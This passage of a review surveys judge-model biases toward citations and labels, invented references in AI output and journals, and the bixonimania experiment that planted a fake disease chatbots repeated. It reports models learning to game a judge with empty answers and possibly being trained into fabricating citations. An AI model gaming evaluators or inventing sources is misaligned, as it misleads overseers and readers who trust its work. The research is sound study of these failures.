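The researchers conclude that judges rank experts highest, followed by people in general, language models and unknown sources. The evidence for ranking experts above other people comes from one judge and one set of questions, and the researchers never compared an expert directly with an ordinary human author. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for each shift is about 14 points if one treats the two runs as separate samples, but it could be smaller because both runs used the same texts. The 18-point shift is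 therefore probably real, but the 7-point shift is doubtful on its own. The rest of the ranking has better support, because all twelve comparisons between human, model and unknown sources went in the predicted direction.

Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. An explanation needn't mention a label that didn't influence the verdict, so even fully candid explanations from GPT-4o might have mentioned the expert label in only about a fifth of cases. The request for a brief reason may have discouraged such mentions, but it can hardly explain why there were none.

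In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. Nearly all the GPT-4o figures are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they don't count as an independent replication. The table gives the results for short stories.

| Judge | Shift towards "human" over "language model" | Explanations mentioning it | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Explanations mentioning it |
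|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The education shifts are very large, but they come from comparing a flattering label with an insulting one. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges and found that unfavourable cues lowered scores far more than favourable ones raised them. Much of the 74-point shift could therefore be a penalty for the label "uneducated".

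On the factual questions, 76% of Qwen3's explanations and 58% of Gemma's mentioned the education label, compared with at most 7% for each of the other four judges. Mentioning a label does not prove that it influenced the verdict. Qwen3's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity 46% of the time on the same questions, but the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points.

### Citations in more recent judges

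Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judge pairs of answers. Each pair consisted of an answer with its evidence and a copy with source titles, citation marks and repeated evidence added. The additions contained no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie.

On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited copy in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties, and the plain copy almost never won. The researchers then added parts of the citation separately to see which ones mattered:

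| Added to one copy | GPT-5.5 chose it | Claude chose it | DeepSeek chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citation | 74.5% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| Source names only | 58.8% | 28.2% | 9.5% |
| Evidence text without source names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra words without a citation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The copy with only extra words lost nearly every time, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. Naming a source was enough to win many comparisons, especially with GPT-5.5, although a full citation had more effect. The experiment tested redundant citations, not invented ones, but an equally plausible invented source might well have had the same effect, since the judges had no instruction to look anything up.

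Citations mattered much less when the answers differed in substance. Zhao and colleagues removed a necessary step from the evidence in some answers and gave those answers citations. Even without a warning about citations, all three judges preferred the complete, uncited answer at least 99.5% of the time, so citations seem to matter mainly when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

Even if citations only break ties between otherwise equal answers, they can change a leaderboard. When GPT-5.5 judged a competition between four versions of a question-answering system, the version with complete answers and citations scored 98.2 out of 100, and the version with the same answers but no citations scored 66.6. After the researchers removed the citations in a separate step, the two scored 83.2 and 83.0. DeepSeek barely distinguished the two versions even without that step, so its preference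 in the first experiment depended on how the test was set up.

Xu and colleagues found almost no effect when they added plausible academic citations to answers that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated one at a time from 1 to 10. Across nine sets of questions, the average change ranged from −0.16 to +0.21 points, with an overall mean of about +0.02. These results conflict with Zhao's, perhaps partly because the judges were different and partly because Zhao's judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. A slight preference can decide between two equally good answers but will rarely move a score by a whole point. Search Arena's voters, who tended to prefer answers with more citations, also compared two answers.

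These judges' explanations mentioned citations more often than those of Marioriyad's judges mentioned labels. In the sets of explanations that Zhao and colleagues analysed, every explanation for choosing a cited copy mentioned sources or citations. Ye and colleagues also describe cases in which judges openly favoured answers with fake references. A judge can present a citation as a merit of the answer, but an author's label has no obvious place in an explanation about correctness and clarity. Reading a judge's explanations may therefore reveal a bias towards citations but miss a bias towards experts.

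Warning models not to favour citations can help, but a warning that is too strict can make them overlook better evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested models as judges on pairs of answers in which the cited one was slightly vaguer. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. A mild instruction not to prefer a response merely because it looked cited reduced all three rates to zero, and the judges still recognised at least 96.5% of the answers with better evidence. A much stricter instruction told them to declare a tie whenever the final answers matched. They mostly followed it, and recognised the better evidence only 2% to 15% of the time.

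### Proof before preference

A model acting as a judge *rationalises* when a cue influences its verdict but it justifies the verdict by the text's content. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using five small open models to compare summaries of documents. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was clearly better. Labels attributed the summaries to either a language model or older software.

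In one test, the judges gave a verdict on summaries with the wrong labels, then judged the same summaries again with the correct labels. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

The researchers' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect its evidence before it may choose:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
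2. It scores each summary using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict that refers to the notes.

With Proof-Before-Preference, the judges changed their verdicts after seeing the correct labels in 5% to 22% of cases. Asking them to consider the same four criteria without locking the notes first made almost no difference, and they still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, it gained 4 to 11 points with ordinary judging, 9 to 14 with the criteria alone, and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference.

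The procedure also makes judges declare more ties. Without labels, they declared ties for 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs, compared with almost none under ordinary judging. A judge that keeps declaring ties will rarely change its verdict, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the criteria alone also produced ties in 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs and did nothing to stop the later changes of verdict.

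Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tested only summaries. Their judges could compare every claim with the original document. A judge grading an answer with an invented reference has no such document to check against, and might copy the reference into its notes as evidence. We therefore don't know whether the procedure works against invented references.

### Model reviewers of scientific papers

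Some peer reviewers already have language models write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine-written text. The analysis flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference as entirely AI-generated.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that model reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with fabricated results, and often gave a paper a passing score even after raising concerns about its integrity. Even with measures meant to help them detect the fabrications, the reviewers did barely better than chance.

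Model reviewers also seem to respond to prestige. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) summarises several simulations of peer review in which models favoured elite institutions and prominent authors. People have shown the same bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of model reviewers, describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

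### Does the bias spread through training?

Models can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as its only reward. Some judges accept empty answers, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The model learned to use a trick like this in 12 of the 36 main training runs.

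In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest expected number of rewards:

rewards per step = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. In the main runs, no trick with an expected number of rewards below 1.92 per step took hold.

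Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training, because only 19 of its 174,760 ordinary answers had contained one. In three runs without planted tricks, the model learned none. Invented references wouldn't need planting, since models already produce them. The formula suggests that a model could easily learn to use them if a judge rewarded them, but the researchers didn't test references.

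Naboulsi looked for signs that ordinary training had already had this effect, putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some tested before post-training and some after. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

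Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It gave a higher score to the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A judge that merely counts sources would therefore reward the behaviour, but the result does not show that the judges or human raters used in the models' training did so.

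Naboulsi expected that if rewards had taught the models to fabricate, the increase would be largest on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations that they couldn't fulfil honestly. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a judge that credits unchecked citations and one with a judge that ignores them, and then count the fabricated references in each copy's answers.

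## Estimating how many invented references are in circulation

Naboulsi's post-trained models had a fabrication rate of 56.7%, while the best-known audit of medical papers found an invented reference in one of every 277 recent papers. The two figures measure different things, so they are compatible.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 papers take four references each from a language model, and that the model invents 20% of the references it suggests. That makes 800 invented references. If the authors catch 600 of them, the other 200 get published, spread over roughly 185 papers. All of these statements are then true:

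- The model invents 20% of references when asked.
- About 1.9% of papers contain at least one invented reference.
- There are 200 invented references per 10,000 papers.
- If papers average 40 references, 0.05% of all published references are invented.

The 20% figure depends only on the model and the request. The other figures also depend on how many authors get references from a model and how carefully they check them.

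### References that models invent when asked

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, 10 to 30 at a time. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and classed the reference as invalid if it found no close match. The researchers treated invalid references as fabricated. They checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

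| Model | References invented |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% |

The other five models fell between 42% and 87%. Across all 13, about half of the 331,809 readable references were invented.

The subject mattered nearly as much as the model. The average rate of invented references ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek invented only 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in "other computer science". Claude, one of the better models overall, invented 97.2% of its references in digital libraries.

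Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Many 2025 papers came out after the models' training had ended, so they could hardly have been in the training text. The genuine references that the models produced most often were to famous papers. Both results fit the theory of Kalai and colleagues that models mostly make errors on facts that seldom appear in their training text.

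Some of the failures came from the request itself. Grok invented all of its references in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining pieces of the example papers in the prompt. Few authors ask for 30 references in a whole field at once, and Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

The rates are also a poor guide to research tools that use retrieval. The researchers turned on web search in some runs and saw no consistent benefit, but they used an intermediary service and warn that the setting may not have activated the developers' full search tools. A tool that cites only what it has retrieved should rarely list an invented paper, though it can repeat a false database entry like the one Tay found on Google Scholar.

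### References that reach medical journals

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* reporting an audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They looked up 97.1 million references and counted one as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. They used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies, such as abbreviated titles.

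An analysis found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, then reached one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. HealthDay puts the rate at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

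News reports often describe this as a twelvefold increase, which matches the figure for late 2025, but by early 2026 the increase was about fourteenfold. The share of affected papers grew only tenfold. The two differ because affected papers also came to contain more fabricated references on average. Dividing one measure by the other gives about 1.1 per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. Topaz described one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

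Review articles had the highest rate of invented references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This is unfortunate because doctors and people who write clinical guidelines often read a review instead of the original studies.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged were still uncorrected, which means only about 45 had received any correction.

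The audit's *precision*, the share of flagged references that are fabricated, was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 were probably genuine. The bigger uncertainty is how many fabrications it missed. Practical Neurology notes as limitations that the team didn't estimate this and excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical index assigns to each paper it lists. Because a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier or a made-up one, and many invented references probably carry none.

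### Why other counts are higher

Xu and colleagues also checked 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking the flagged ones by hand. The assistants confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers checked. Among papers published in 2025, the share was 1.61%, over seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for the same year.

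Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The 1.07% includes references to real papers under badly wrong titles. One of these, which garbled the title of an image recognition paper called "AugMix", appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers suspect that it came from the citation button on a widely used conference website. The share of affected papers falls to 0.86% if only references that nobody could trace are counted.

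Most of what remains is older than the current generation of AI tools. The share of papers with an invalid reference was already between 0.76% and 0.98% every year from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 it rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 105 papers, and only this increase is plausibly due to newer writing habits. Counting only the increase, the conferences' rate is three to four times that of the medical journals, which could easily be because computer scientists use language models more.

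To see what their software had missed, the researchers checked 400 of the references it had passed and found no invalid ones. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean over 16,000 invalid ones, compared with the 739 they found.

A team at Cornell, Berkeley and other universities used a statistical method that doesn't require a verdict on any single reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references with several databases. Some references always fail to match, because the software misreads them or the work is obscure. The researchers measured this failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess since then:

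invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site where physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, its equivalent in biology. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a large archive of published biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues project 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

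| Study | What it counts | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers with a reference that no database contains | 1 in 458 |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security papers with an untraceable or badly wrong reference | 1 in 62 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched references above the earlier level, in four collections | 146,932 references |

Topaz and colleagues also audited papers from PubMed Central, so the two biomedical results should be comparable, but they differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the audit found in more than three years. That is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, against 51 in the audit a few months later.

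The audit's figure is almost certainly too low because of the references it left out. The higher estimate could be too high because it treats every excess unmatched reference as invented. If authors now cite very recent preprints and other works not yet in the databases more often than they used to, that would inflate the estimate. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing non-academic sources and running a final search on Google Scholar, and they consider their figure a lower bound. The true number for biomedicine is probably much closer to theirs than to the audit's, but nobody has yet checked this by hand in a random sample of recent papers.

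### How they get past authors and reviewers

Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in unmatched references came mainly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, while papers with half or more unmatched remained rare. Journals therefore could not largely solve the problem by removing a few fraudulent papers. Authors who each take a handful of suggestions from a model and miss one bad one would produce this pattern.

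Journal prestige offers limited protection against invented references. The most cited tenth of biomedical journals had clearly fewer of them and the least cited tenth had clearly more, but rates in between showed no consistent trend. Publication also removes few of the errors in preprints. When the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, 85.3% of the references counted as invented were still there. Some of these may be real but obscure works that authors had no reason to remove, so the true rate for invented references could be lower.

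Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers to find out why so few people notice. They recruited through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members, and got 94 usable replies. These were some of the answers:

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents (94) | Copy ready-made reference entries without checking | 41.5% |
| All respondents (94) | Consider authors mainly responsible for accurate references | 91.5% |
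| Users of AI tools (75) | Cite papers that AI suggests without reading them | 17.3% |
| Users of AI tools (75) | See invented references "often" or "very often" | 41.3% |
| Reviewers (30) | Don't check references thoroughly | 76.7% |
| Reviewers (30) | Have never suspected a fake reference in a submission | 80.0% |

The 76.7% comes from only 30 reviewers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. The paper reports that 86.7% said they verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who copy them unchecked.

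The paper's discussion section adds that people who used AI inserted invalid references significantly more often than people who didn't. The survey can't support this claim because it asked people about their habits and didn't examine their reference lists.

### What caused the increase

Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the fabricated references they found in their audit. They name three possible causes: careless use of AI writing tools, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers. These causes overlap, since a paper mill can also use a language model.

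The timing suggests that AI is causing the increase in invented references. Topaz's team and Zhao's both found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues think the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that supply references as they write.

At the AI and security conferences, invalid references didn't increase until 2025, and Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to AI agents that draft whole sections of a paper. Publication delays may be a simpler explanation. Authors had submitted most papers in the 2024 proceedings by the middle of that year, so an increase that began in mid-2024 would barely show up before 2025.

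Better evidence comes from comparing papers with each other. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more AI-assisted writing. That correlation leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained, and the link could partly reflect rushed authors who both rely on AI and don't check their references.

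Papers with invented references tend to have inexperienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last-named authors on similar papers without invented references. They may be newcomers who don't know the literature well enough to spot a false title, but they could also be paper mill customers.

Some invented references don't come from a model, as Tay's example from before ChatGPT shows. But careless use of AI is the most likely explanation for most of the increase in current papers.

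Some of the invented references on arXiv also gained authority from the real researchers named as their authors. These researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named on comparable genuine references.

### Government reports, consultancies and courts

Outside science, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Nobody knows how many government or consultancy reports contain invented sources, because nobody has checked a large sample of them.

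The best-known government case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which the US administration published in May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the sources the report cited didn't seem to exist. Officials downplayed the matter, according to a *Science* article that Zhao and colleagues cite.

A few months later, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report with invented references. In June 2026, a report by KPMG, another of the big four accounting and consulting firms, was found to have the same problem. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, relays a warning from the detection company GPTZero that invented citations are on the rise. GPTZero sells tools for finding them, so it stands to gain from the warning, but the scientific counts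 also show a rise.

Court filings are easier to track because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, refers to sanctions in over 2,000 court cases. The figure comes from a personal newsletter, so it is only a rough guide, and it may include cases where the judge only issued a warning. In a well-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023.

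People caught citing invented references don't always check the replacements. In a federal case in Nevada, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, submitted a brief that cited nonexistent cases. Their corrected version contained more of them, Masnick (2026) reports in *ai hallucinations*. In an article in the medical journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, 12 of the 14 references didn't exist. The author said she had submitted the list by mistake, mentioned a brain injury, and told Retraction Watch that she could supply the right one. Her first replacement list contained more nonexistent works, but the works in her second were real.

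Zhao and colleagues expect invented material to be more common outside science, where there is often no index to check it against. That seems right for government and consultancy reports but is less obvious for courts, which have comprehensive databases of past cases and where opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up every citation. Courts may therefore look worse than other institutions partly because they catch more invented citations.

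### Have newer models ended the problem?

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) of 28 November led with "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, in which Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and looked up every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets their results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented citations is at or close to zero.

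This is a large improvement, and it means the GhostCite figures no longer describe the best models. GPT-5 invented 51% of its references in the GhostCite test as recently as 2025. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because a model writing a literature review can choose the works it knows best, whereas GhostCite required a fixed number of references even in obscure fields.

Some of the models Queen and Zou tested still invented citations. They call a finding "expired" when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, so the finding from this experiment could count as expired with about 11% of citations still fake. They also found that invention in niche subjects had weakened but not expired, and those are the subjects where authors most need help and are least able to spot a mistake.

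Published papers also lag well behind the models. Turner mentions a study of AI in education that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but that *PLOS One* received in December 2025 and published in April 2026. The latest papers in Topaz's audit date from February 2026 and the latest in Zhao's from August 2025, so neither audit measures the effect of the models of autumn 2026 on the literature. If the newest models have stopped inventing references, the rate per 10,000 papers should fall during 2027. If it keeps rising, authors are probably using older or cheaper models, or copying false references from earlier papers.

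A fall in the rate would not remove the invented references already in print, nearly all of which remain uncorrected. The rate also may not fall, because people may change their habits as models improve. In the example of 10,000 papers, the model invented 20% of its suggestions and 200 fakes were published. Suppose a better model invents only 1%, but every author now takes four references from it. There would then be 400 fakes among 40,000 suggestions. If authors still catch three quarters of them, they will publish 100, half as many as before, but if they stop checking because the model is nearly always right, all 400 will be published, twice as many as before.

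## Tracing how an invented study or institution comes to be accepted

Audits of published papers show how many fabricated references get into print, but not how people come to believe in one. The best-documented example of that process is bixonimania, an eyelid disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented in 2024. Because they had invented it, they could trace later mentions back to their own texts.

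### Planting a disease

Osmanovic Thunström explained her reasoning in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She lectures on language models, mostly to medical and psychology students, and had noticed that few people, even in AI, understood how text on the web ends up in a model's answers. She wanted an example she could follow from beginning to end. She invented a university because universities rank highly as sources of information, and a researcher because people value individual scientists above companies. She also put the disease's name in blogs because the programs that collect web pages for training include them.

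Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Even the name was a hint that the condition was invented, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

| Date | What happened | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A post about the disease appears on Medium, a blogging site | None, since anyone can post |
| 26 April 2024 | Preprints.org, which posts studies before peer review, publishes the first paper | The site's screening |
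| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real | The chatbots' choice of sources |
| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org publishes the second paper | The site's screening |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, publishes a study that cites the second paper | The study's authors, reviewers and editors |

Preprints.org screened the papers in some way. It received the first one, credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April and approved it ten days later. It published the second two days after submission.

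The team had filled both papers with warnings:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".
- His employer, Asteria Horizon University, doesn't exist. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), spells it two ways.
- The results section of that paper contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature".
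- The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Its full title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".
- The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".
- The first paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

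Neither abstract contains any of the plain admissions. A person or program that read only the first abstract would see claims that the disease affects about one person in 90,000 and that software can detect it with 92% accuracy.

Someone who knew the subject could still have recognised both papers as fake from their abstracts. Both abstracts give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The second also refers to skin types "Q and Z" on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

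Three of the second paper's references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team began circulating the name. A reader who skimmed the list would think that other groups were already studying the condition.

### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats the chatbot answers he described from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

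The questions that didn't name bixonimania are better evidence, because a model will sometimes accept a term that the user introduces. But when Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first proposed conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out pain and said that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was considering blue-light glasses. Those details included the one supposed cause that sets the disease apart.

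She designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But training probably doesn't explain the first answers, which came within weeks of the first blog post and before the second paper was online. Developers usually need months to train and release a model. Copilot and Gemini could already search the web, so they had probably found the planted pages. Training may have contributed later, since chatbots were still suggesting the disease in 2025.

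Osmanovic Thunström describes no control condition, so the case doesn't show that the academic format persuaded the chatbots. She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out, and thought the blog posts were too few to matter, but the chatbots picked up both. The blogs might have been enough without any university or paper. To find out, researchers would need at least three more invented diseases:

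- one that appears only in blogs
- one that appears only in a preprint
- one that nobody has written about anywhere, to measure how often chatbots simply play along

After the *Nature* article, several chatbots began to answer correctly. Nobody seems to have tested the models of autumn 2026 systematically, and bixonimania would no longer be a good test. Many articles online now expose it as an invention, so a model can answer correctly without noticing anything wrong with the original papers. Testing whether chatbots have become better at judging sources would require a new invention.

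### From preprint to journal

The *Cureus* study was real research on dark circles around the eyes. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with the condition at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this pattern, the researchers called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint.

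The researchers added that further work on the mechanism was "underway". The preprint had only called for such work, so the claim became stronger as it was passed on. The claim is one sentence in a long paper, and none of the measurements depend on it. But it offered an explanation for something the researchers had seen in their own patients, and people seldom check a source closely when it agrees with them.

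Nobody had to open the preprint to become suspicious. The lead author's surname and the "r-BS design" are both in the *Cureus* reference list.

An automated check would probably have passed the reference, because the preprint was a real document at a working address and made the claim for which Banchhor and colleagues cited it. Somebody had to read the preprint to find out that the study it described was invented.

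Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers from before and after November 2024.

*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Preprints.org withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep on 10 April, three days after the *Nature* report, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content", and has since taken down the other one. A paper whose text openly stated that it was made up had stayed online for about two years.

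Scientists did not widely accept the disease, though. The *Cureus* study seems to be the only peer-reviewed paper publicly identified as citing it. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers spotted the disease in other manuscripts, but nobody has a record of any such manuscripts.

### How an index creates a record for a missing paper

Anyone who doubted that bixonimania was real could open the papers about it. The Williamson and Piattoeva reference has 43 citations on Google Scholar, but no such paper exists. Tay explains how a scholarly index can make a nonexistent paper look real.

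An index that counts citations works in four steps:

1. It collects a set of scholarly works.
2. It extracts the list of references from each one.
3. It tries to match every reference to a work it already holds.
4. It adds up the matches to get each work's citation count.

The third step often fails, because authors abbreviate journal titles, misspell names and leave out details. An index can ignore references it can't match, but Google Scholar creates a *stub record* for some of them, using the title and authors given in other people's reference lists. The stub has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a citation count, which goes up when another author copies the invented reference.

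Stubs have a legitimate use, because many real works exist only in print or outside the places that Google Scholar searches. Tay's own blog posts have stubs because scholars have cited them. A stub for an obscure printed report looks much like one for a paper that never existed. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a stub only after several works cite a reference. If so, a few people would have to copy an invented reference without checking it before it got a stub.

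A high citation count is poor evidence that a study exists. People who look for an invented study and can't find it will probably leave it out of their own articles, so most of its citations come from people who didn't look. At least some of the people who cite a real study will have read it.

Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so chatbots rarely retrieve a stub directly. They can still get its details from library search systems, reference managers and academic networking sites that reuse Google Scholar's data. Some publishing platforms also turn every reference into a link to the reader's library. If the work is invented, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue entry, where the reader can request a copy.

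A model that searches the web may also find the articles that cite the invented work, as the free version of ChatGPT did. Each new article gives later searches another page to find, and laboratory tests suggest that models give weight to repetition even when the copies add no evidence. Tay calls this loop "citogenesis", the webcomic *xkcd*'s word for Wikipedia errors that get into published sources, which Wikipedia then cites as support for them.

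Tay doubts that models learn these references in training, because each one makes up a tiny share of the training data. Nobody has tested this. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from what models find when they search, as it probably did in bixonimania's first weeks.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the indexes behind many AI research tools, don't seem to create stubs, but they can match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gets a false citation, and the invented reference appears to point to a real source.

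Tay relies on one well-documented example and his understanding of how indexes work. He doesn't estimate how many stubs refer to works that never existed, and he calls for better data on how such references spread.

### Front institutes and fake journalists

Some people build false authorities to influence politics. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its website published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia and claimed that the institute's experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky.

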